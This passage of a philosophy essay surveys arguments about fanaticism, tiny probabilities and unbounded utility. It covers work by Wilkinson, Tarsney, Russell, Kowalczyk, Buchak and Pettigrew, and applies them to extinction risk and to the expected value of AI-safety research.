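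An opponent of fanaticism can avoid this inconsistency only by saying that there is some tiny probability at which no prize, however large, is better than even the smallest sure good. Then somewhere between that probability and certainty there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that an astronomical benefit at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one. I find this as hard to believe as fanaticism. The inconsistency about scale is easier to accept, at least for someone who already thinks that extra lives matter less under risk when there are many of them.

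Wilkinson's next objection adapts the one about average welfare and the ancient Egyptians. He supposes that the 90 billion unaffected people lived in the distant past, so a donor with a bounded utility function might need to study Egyptology before choosing a charity. To avoid this, a theory must satisfy what he calls Background Independence, the condition that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two prospects never changes their ranking. Some theories that reject fanaticism satisfy it, and he uses a result of Christian Tarsney's against them.

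### When uncertainty makes a long shot dominant

Stochastic dominance normally doesn't rank a sure good against a long shot, because the sure good is more likely to produce something and the long shot is more likely to produce a lot. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, showed that one option can dominate the other when both come with the same independent uncertainty about the rest of the world.

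Suppose we can either save one life for sure or take a 1 per cent chance of saving a vast number. Let B be the value of everything else, measured in lives, and suppose B may fall short of some level of total value. Saving the one life closes the shortfall only if it is one life or less. The gamble closes it only if the gamble pays off and the shortfall is no larger than the prize. So the gamble is at least as likely as the sure life to reach the level if the shortfall is one life or less in at most 1 per cent of the cases where the prize would cover it. If this holds at every level, the gamble dominates.

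It fails if B follows an ordinary bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 lives. B rarely falls more than 1,000 lives below the centre, but when it does, it passes that level by one life or less about 10 per cent of the time. The sure life therefore does better at that level.

A Cauchy distribution has a similar hump but much heavier tails, so extreme values are far more common. If B follows a Cauchy distribution with a 50 per cent chance of lying within 100 lives of its centre, the figure at the same low level is only about 0.1 per cent, and it stays below 1 per cent at every level. A large enough prize then makes the gamble dominate. If the chance of winning is smaller, the distribution must be wider. For a one-in-a-billion chance, it is wide enough if B has a 50 per cent chance of lying within a billion lives of the centre.

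Wilkinson's Indology objection applies this to the Indus Valley Civilisation (about 3300 to 1300 BCE), which we know even less about than we do about ancient Egypt. Suppose your uncertainty about how well its people lived has this heavy-tailed shape. If you accept stochastic dominance, you must prefer the gamble. You could spend years on archaeology and learn exactly how good their lives were. If you reject fanaticism and accept Background Independence, you would then judge the gamble no better than the sure thing, whatever you learned. You know this in advance, but you must still prefer the gamble until you have done the research.

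### Tarsney's permissive view

Tarsney makes stochastic dominance the only requirement of rational choice, so an option is permissible as long as no alternative dominates it. In the August 2020 version of his paper, he argues that with enough background uncertainty, this requirement gives most of the plausible rankings that expected value gives. Without that uncertainty it would seem far too weak, since most options don't dominate each other in isolation. For the most extreme gambles, the background uncertainty is not spread widely enough, so the theory neither requires nor forbids them.

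The more uncertain we are, the more extreme a gamble must be before we may turn it down. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that the value of distant events roughly tracks the number of inhabited planets, which is so uncertain that many gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance of success, and probably less, are dominant. Even a little confidence in a heavy-tailed distribution can make our overall uncertainty heavy-tailed enough for this result.

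This seems to me the most attractive way to resist fanaticism, but the Indus Valley case is still a problem for it. The gamble can be compulsory before the archaeologists investigate and optional afterwards, whatever they find. Russell calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted" because, under the theory, extreme gambles are only incomparable with safe options, not worse.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that we shouldn't want more than this. Real decisions rarely offer a choice between a sure thing and a tiny chance. A voter's candidate, for example, usually has a decent chance of winning already, and one more vote raises it slightly. To capture our dislike of long shots in general, a theory would have to imply that some sure improvement is always better than a sufficiently small shift in probability from a much worse outcome to a much better one. Tarsney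 shows that anyone who follows this rule will have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

The table shows the pattern with three equally likely states. Each step adds 1 in every state and then subtracts 4 in one of them.

| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one step | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two steps | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three steps | 3 | 3 | 3 |

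Someone who ignores chances of one in three would approve every step and end up with 3 for certain instead of 4. For someone who ignores only chances below one in 10^15, the cycle takes at least 10^15 steps. The proof assumes only that preferences are never circular, that a better certain outcome is preferred to a worse one, and that for every outcome there is a better one. Bounded utility and tail discounting normally satisfy all three conditions, so neither can reject long shots in every case.

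### Russell's reply

Accepting fanaticism also leads to a problem, because fanaticism generates St Petersburg prospects even without expected-value reasoning. If fanaticism is true, then for any good outcome there is a second outcome such that a one-half chance of it is better than getting the first for certain. There is then a third such that a one-quarter chance of it is better than getting the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers all these chances together is better than each of its possible outcomes.

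Beckstead and Thomas show that, with modest further assumptions, fanatics must also prefer any chance of infinite value to any finite good. They imagine descendants who can either build a finite utopia or look for a way to produce infinite value, though the descendants are nearly certain that this is impossible. Fanatics would probably spend almost everything on the search and continue until they were certain it was impossible.

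Russell uses these prospects against the Indology argument. Suppose a prospect X is better than each of its outcomes, and an independent game Y has the same odds and slightly better prizes, none of them as good as X itself. By dominance, Y is better than X. But as in Lin's case, X is better once we know which prize Y gave, whichever it was. The reflection principle that the Indology argument relies on then implies that Y is not better than X now, which contradicts dominance. So reflection and dominance together rule out fanaticism, and since Wilkinson's argument uses both to support it, the argument's premises are inconsistent.

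One way out is to restrict reflection to questions with finitely many answers, as Savage's Sure Thing Principle does. This removes the inconsistency but also blocks Wilkinson's argument, because the heavy-tailed background has infinitely many possible values. Russell proves that the Sure Thing Principle, stochastic dominance, Background Independence and some weaker assumptions together still imply that fanaticism is true of good outcomes or of bad ones.

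An example shows why bad outcomes matter. Suppose n happy lives have a utility of −2^(−n), which is −1 for none, −1/2 for one, −1/4 for two, and never reaches zero. Adding b lives to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by 2^(−b), which can't change a ranking, so the number of happy lives in ancient Egypt doesn't affect which option is better. A sure happy life is also better than any gamble with less than an even chance of success. But if we extend the formula to miserable lives by letting n be negative, one miserable life has a utility of −2, ten have −1,024, and utility has no lower bound. One miserable life for certain is then better than a one-in-a-billion risk of thirty. Background Independence forces this result because it requires the same caution about miserable lives as about happy ones.

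Russell thinks it is too early to be confident in any of these views. I think he has shown that the Indus Valley case can't settle the matter in Wilkinson's favor, since fanatics also change their minds predictably.

### Living with unbounded utility

Rejecting fanaticism may not be enough to avoid acting on it. Suppose you are unsure which moral theory is true, you maximise expected utility under that uncertainty, and you follow the theories whenever they all agree. If each theory also ranks gambles by expected utility, then by a theorem of John Harsanyi's your utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. If even one of theirs is unbounded, the sum is too, barring an unlikely cancellation. Beckstead and Thomas think this could count against this treatment of moral uncertainty, but the result gives people who doubt fanaticism a reason to want a workable theory of unbounded utility.

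Goodsell tries to supply one in *Unbounded Utility* and *Decision theory unbound*. He keeps stochastic dominance and as much as he can of the classical theory of Savage, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and he proves that his axioms are consistent. He thinks this makes more radical departures, such as ignoring small chances, unnecessary. He has to give up the countable version of the Sure Thing Principle and also Continuity, which rules out goods so great that any chance of them, however small, is better than some lesser good for certain. A St Petersburg ticket is such a good. The consistency proof shows that unbounded utility is coherent, but it doesn't give anyone who finds the countable principle obvious a reason to abandon it.

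In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kacper Kowalczyk defends fanaticism only for rescues, using premises that many critics of fanaticism accept. In one example, a volcano threatens two islands, and one boat can reach only one of them. The boat is certain to reach the small island, where one person lives, but has a one-in-three chance of reaching the large island, where four live.

Suppose first that nobody knows which of the five people is on which island. If the boat heads for the small island, each person has a 1/5 chance of rescue, or 3/15. If it heads for the large one, each has a 4/5 × 1/3 chance, or 4/15. Heading for the large island is better for everyone, so it is surely the better choice. If everyone's life counts equally, learning who is where shouldn't change this, because each choice still saves as many people in each kind of weather as it did before. So the large island is also the better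 choice when we know where everyone is.

The argument works for any numbers. If there are n people on the small island, m on the large one and a probability p of reaching the large one, the large island is the better choice whenever p × m is greater than n, which is the expected-value rule. Each person compares only their two chances of being saved, so nobody has to weigh a small chance of a huge benefit against a sure smaller one. Even someone who ignores tiny probabilities in their own life could accept the argument, as could many people who are averse to risk or doubt that small benefits to many can outweigh a large benefit to one.

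Kowalczyk thinks we can still be right to hesitate over particular long shots. Suppose an expert says a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. If the estimate could be off by 1 in 100 quadrillion either way, the expected number of lives saved is between 0.25 and 2.25, so it is unclear whether the donation is better than saving one life for sure.

The argument leads to a contradiction once infinitely many people might need rescuing. Suppose there is an endless row of people in danger. One plan saves the first person with probability 1/3, the first two with probability 2/9, the first four with probability 4/27, and so on. The other plan skips the first person and, with the same probabilities, saves the next one, the two after that, the four after those, and so on. The first plan gives everyone in the row a better chance, but both plans have the same odds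 of saving any given number of people. Kowalczyk's principles therefore imply both that the first plan is better and that the two are equally good. The expected number of people saved is infinite under both plans.

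## What follows for extinction and AI risk

These paradoxes may matter in practice, even though nobody is likely to face an endless row of people in danger. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that we already face something worse than a St Petersburg prospect. If his model of the distant future has any chance of being right, the total value of the future has no expected value, not even an infinite one, whatever we do.

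### Settlements that multiply and die out

In the model, our descendants spread to settlements so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. This is physically plausible because the universe's accelerating expansion will eventually prevent even light from travelling between distant galaxies. Each year, each settlement has some chance of founding another and some chance of dying out. The future's total value is proportional to the settlements' combined years of existence and is equally likely to be positive or negative.

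If settlements reproduce exactly as fast as they die, they are certain to die out eventually, but enormous totals are surprisingly likely. For a large total v, the probability density is proportional to v^(−3/2), so the chance of exceeding a given total halves each time that total quadruples. Each fourfold step therefore adds twice as much to the expected value as the last, whereas every prize in the St Petersburg game adds the same amount. Good futures contribute plus infinity and bad ones minus infinity, so the sum is undefined. We then can't use expected value to show that saving a child is better than doing nothing. This is true even if we give the model only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, because a trillionth of infinity is still infinite.

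An earlier version, Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, gives the formula behind the model and adds in a footnote that the expected value is also undefined if settlements reproduce faster than they die. The formula doesn't support this in the way he needs. With a birth rate of λ and a death rate of μ, the density at large totals is proportional to

v^(−3/2) × e^(−(√λ − √μ)² v).

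The second factor equals 1 when the rates are equal, but otherwise it shrinks so fast that the finite totals contribute only a finite amount. If λ is greater than μ, a line that starts with one settlement dies out with probability μ/λ. For example, if settlements reproduce twice as fast as they die, the line has an even chance of never ending. The problem then comes from infinite outcomes, which Wilkinson wanted to avoid.

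So his result for finite outcomes requires the two rates to be exactly equal, which seems an unlikely coincidence. A simpler derivation, which is not Wilkinson's, doesn't require this. When settlements die faster than they reproduce, one settlement and its descendants last for 1/(μ − λ) settlement-years on average. Suppose we think the gap between the rates is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 per cent a year. It then has a 90 per cent chance of being above 0.1 per cent, a 9 per cent chance of being between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent, and so on. Each range is a tenth as likely as the one before, but the totals in it are ten times as large on average. Every range therefore adds about 230 settlement-years to the expected total, and there are infinitely many ranges, so this is a St Petersburg prospect. The same is true whenever the probability density stays above zero as the gap approaches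 zero.

Some disasters might destroy every settlement at once. Wilkinson replies that we can't be sure such disasters are physically possible. He could also have replied that they don't necessarily make the expected total finite. If the number of settlements doubles, on average, at least as fast as the chance of having avoided such a disaster halves, the expected total is still infinite, even though extinction is certain eventually.

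Physical limits are a more serious objection. The cosmic expansion that isolates settlements also puts all but a finite number of galaxies out of reach, and a finite amount of matter can't support an unlimited number of settlements. Any cap on the total makes its expected value finite. Wilkinson concedes that endless growth may be impossible but says we don't know that it is. In the earlier paper, he mentions speculative physics in which a civilisation could create new universes and move into them.

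This reply relies heavily on a tiny probability. Wilkinson doubts that we have to assign a non-zero probability to somebody one day playing a game with an undefined expected value. He says that accepting that any outcome is possible doesn't commit us to accepting that every probability distribution over outcomes is possible. Someone confident about the physical limits could likewise deny that we have to assign a non-zero probability to Wilkinson's model. But a person who gives the model any chance can't dismiss it merely because it is unlikely.

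### Trimming the tails

Wilkinson thinks it would be absurd to conclude that no option is ever better than another, so he extends expected value with his Invariant Value Theory. The theory arranges a prospect's outcomes from worst to best, trims the same small probability from each end and adds up the probability-weighted value of the rest. The prospect's value is the number this sum approaches as the trimmed probability shrinks to zero, if there is one. This agrees with expected value wherever expected value exists, and gives any symmetric prospect the value at its midpoint. To compare two options, Wilkinson takes the difference between them at each percentile and applies the same trimming to those differences.

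If the future is equally likely to be good or bad, survival is worth zero and there is no reason to prevent extinction. Wilkinson considers good futures more likely, since people generally try to make their descendants happy. Suppose that, if humanity survives, the future is good with probability g and bad with probability b, with tails of the same shape. Working through the sum shows that the largest outcomes contribute an amount proportional to

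p² × (g² − b²) / ε,

where p is the chance of survival and ε is the probability trimmed from each end. As ε approaches zero, this grows without limit if g is greater than b. Any increase in p, however small, eventually outweighs any finite benefit. If b is greater, any increase in p is worse than any finite loss. Wilkinson accepts both verdicts: reducing extinction risk is infinitely better than not reducing it if the future leans towards good, and infinitely worse if it leans towards bad. Making future lives more likely to be good is infinitely better either way.

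Whether extinction comes out as good or bad depends heavily on how we trim probability from each end of the prospect. If bad futures have a probability of 55 per cent and good ones 45 per cent, equal trimming makes survival infinitely bad, but trimming twice as much probability from the bad end makes it infinitely good. Wilkinson defends equal trimming as the only method that always values symmetric prospects at their midpoint. That is a good reason to use it for symmetric prospects, but a weak reason to rely on it when deciding whether human extinction would be infinitely good or bad.

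The theory would also be hard to live by. Saving a child presumably changes the chance of human extinction by some tiny amount, and nobody knows in which direction. If we have even a slight reason to guess one way, the theory implies that this effect matters more than the child's life.

Wilkinson also assumes that preventing extinction makes every kind of long future more likely in the same proportion. The forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* disputes this, arguing that reducing extinction risk probably shifts probability to worlds only slightly better than those in which humanity dies out soon, so astronomically good futures need not become much more likely. This could remove most of the expected value from an argument like Bostrom's. It makes less difference to Wilkinson's, which needs only a tiny increase in the chance of the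 largest good futures.

### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Another way to make such prospects comparable is to give up risk neutrality. The best-developed alternative is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. List the possible values from worst to best as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and let P₂ be the chance of getting at least u₂, P₃ the chance of getting at least u₃, and so on. The value of the prospect is

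u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

The worst value is guaranteed, and each improvement on it is weighted by a function r of its probability p. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², improvements get less weight than their probability, so bad outcomes get more weight than they do in ordinary expected value.

Suppose survival has a 55 per cent chance of being worth +100 and a 45 per cent chance of being worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is +10. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.55² × 200, or −39.5, so extinction is better. Survival is better only if the chance of a good future exceeds about 71 per cent.

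Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, reaches this conclusion with odds that look much more favourable to survival. He imagines a future that lasts a billion years, with 10 billion people alive at any one time. He gives a one in 100,000 chance that almost all of them live wonderful lives and a one in 10 million chance that almost all live in misery. He puts the chance of extinction within a century at one in 100 and assigns the remaining probability to a mediocre future. A donation that lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 adds about a billion years of wonderful life in expectation, whereas saving a hundred children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years in total.

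With r(p) = p^k and k above 1.5, the ranking reverses, and the donor should pay to hasten extinction. This is only moderate risk aversion. At k = 1.5, for example, a birdwatcher would be indifferent between a guaranteed 35 new species and an even chance of 100 or none. At the same k, the wonderful future's chance of one in 100,000 gets a weight of about one in 32 million, while the miserable future's chance of one in 10 million gets a weight of about one in 7 million. The miserable future therefore gets nearly five times the weight of the wonderful one, though it is a hundred times less likely.

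The argument depends on the low probability Pettigrew assigns to the wonderful future. If that probability were one in ten, and misery were still a hundred times less likely, the wonderful future would get a weight of about 3.2 per cent and misery about 0.15 per cent, and preventing extinction would be better.

Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't risk-averse should choose as if they were when others could be harmed. Suppose the leader of eight roped climbers must decide whether to attempt a dangerous section. If she falls, they all fall. Five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that we should give extra weight to the more cautious people our choices affect. Critics reply that we needn't defer to other people's attitudes to risk, and that it is unclear whose attitudes would count when our choice determines who will exist.

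Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that people may be risk-averse about their own welfare but should maximise expected welfare when only other people's is at stake. Kowalczyk's volcano case supports this, since the option with the higher expected number of rescues gives each person a better chance of being rescued. Buchak (2026), however, argues that taking a risk on someone's behalf is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens between people. Someone who gives priority to the worst off might therefore also give extra weight to the worst outcomes.

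Pettigrew presents his argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as a case for hastening extinction. The challenge has some force, because a longtermist has to explain either why risk aversion is wrong here or why a wonderful future is much more likely than Pettigrew assumes.

### Insurance and lottery tickets

Risk aversion doesn't always count against work on catastrophic risks. Buchak compares three charities that each add 1 unit of expected value. In the example below, which uses illustrative probabilities and the risk function r(p) = p², the world has a 10 per cent chance of being terrible (−100), an 80 per cent chance of being ordinary (0) and a 10 per cent chance of being wonderful (+100).

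| What the charity does | Gain in expected value | Risk-weighted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the chance of the terrible outcome to 9% | 1 | 1.81 |
| Adds 1.25 to the ordinary outcome | 1 | 1.00 |
| Raises the chance of the wonderful outcome to 11% | 1 | 0.21 |

A risk-averse donor prefers insurance against disaster to a sure improvement, and a sure improvement to a small chance of utopia. Aversion to unclear probabilities can reverse the first preference. If the insurance might cut the risk by anything from 0 to 2 percentage points, a donor who puts three-quarters of the weight on the worst estimate values it at half a unit of expected value, which is less than the value of the sure improvement.

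Preventing extinction is therefore insurance only if nothing worse than extinction could happen. Pettigrew includes a billion years of misery among the possible futures, so in that model survival exposes us to the worst outcome.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares actual causes using Buchak's theory and several others. The scores below are orders of magnitude per $1,000 spent. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of good, and −3 at least 1,000 of harm. Because the units vary with the attitude to risk, scores are best compared within a column.

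| Cause | Risk-neutral | Averse to making no difference or doing harm | Averse to the worst outcomes | Averse to the worst outcomes and to unclear probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky extinction-risk project | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Safer extinction-risk project | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The extinction-risk scores assume that a project's effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years. If they last only 100 to 1,000 years, the safer project's risk-neutral score falls from 4 to 2, below that of the hen campaigns. Some scores are negative because a project may achieve nothing or make a catastrophe more likely. In the model for donors who want to make a difference, someone who would need at least a 3 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up the certainty of saving 10 would fund none of the extinction-risk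 projects. A risk-neutral person would need only a 1 per cent chance.

Rethink Priorities acknowledges that many of the model's inputs are guesses and that it leaves out diminishing returns. The model also leaves out futures full of suffering, so its favourable scores for donors who want to avoid the worst outcomes don't answer Pettigrew's argument. The comparison is more useful for showing that two risk-averse donors can disagree about extinction risk if one fears catastrophe and the other fears wasting money.

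### AI risk without astronomical stakes

Discussions of AI risk often focus on the probability of a catastrophe, but a donor or researcher also needs to know how likely their own effort is to prevent one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people now alive, and a research programme would cut that risk by one part in 10,000, to 9.999 per cent. The programme saves 80,000 lives in expectation:

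8 billion × 0.10 × 1/10,000 = 80,000.

This calculation ignores future generations entirely. If the programme cost $80 million, it would save one life in expectation for every $1,000.

People disagree widely about the risk. If the programme cuts it by the same proportion whatever its level, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation when the risk is 1 per cent and 400,000 when it is 50 per cent. The size of the cut is at least as uncertain as the risk, since nobody has a record of averted AI catastrophes to learn from. If the programme needs a thousand people, it saves an average of 80 lives per person at a risk of 10 per cent, and someone whose replacement would have been almost as good adds much less. A higher estimate of the risk doesn't always make the work more valuable. If the risk is high because nobody knows how to control advanced AI, one more researcher may be less likely to help.

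The programme has about a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is small but far larger than the chances that make fanaticism troubling. Someone who ignored chances below one in a million would still count it. Buchak's theory strengthens the case for the programme if everyone's death is the worst possible outcome. With r(p) = p², the gain rises from 80,000 lives to the equivalent of about 144,000. A donor who mainly wants to avoid wasting money may still prefer malaria nets.

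Including the long-term future makes the calculation much harder. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has written that he tried to work out how bad it would be for unaligned AI to take over the world, and how valuable it is to speed up technological progress. When he let value grow in proportion to population, he could find no sensible way to get coherent answers. He says this problem, rather than the impossibility results, first turned him against unbounded utility.

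An AI takeover is harder to evaluate than extinction by asteroid, because the AI might go on to settle the galaxy. We would then have to compare two enormous futures, instead of one enormous future and nothing. On Wilkinson's theory, takeover could be infinitely bad or infinitely good, depending on how likely minds in the AI's future are to flourish or suffer compared with our descendants, and on how likely each future is to last.

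Counting only people alive today avoids this question, but it can't settle every decision. Suppose delaying advanced AI by a year would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 9.999 per cent, but 100,000 people would die waiting for a cure that AI would have found. Among people alive today, the delay would save 80,000 lives in expectation and lose 100,000. Including future generations could easily reverse that result, but would require an answer to Christiano's question.
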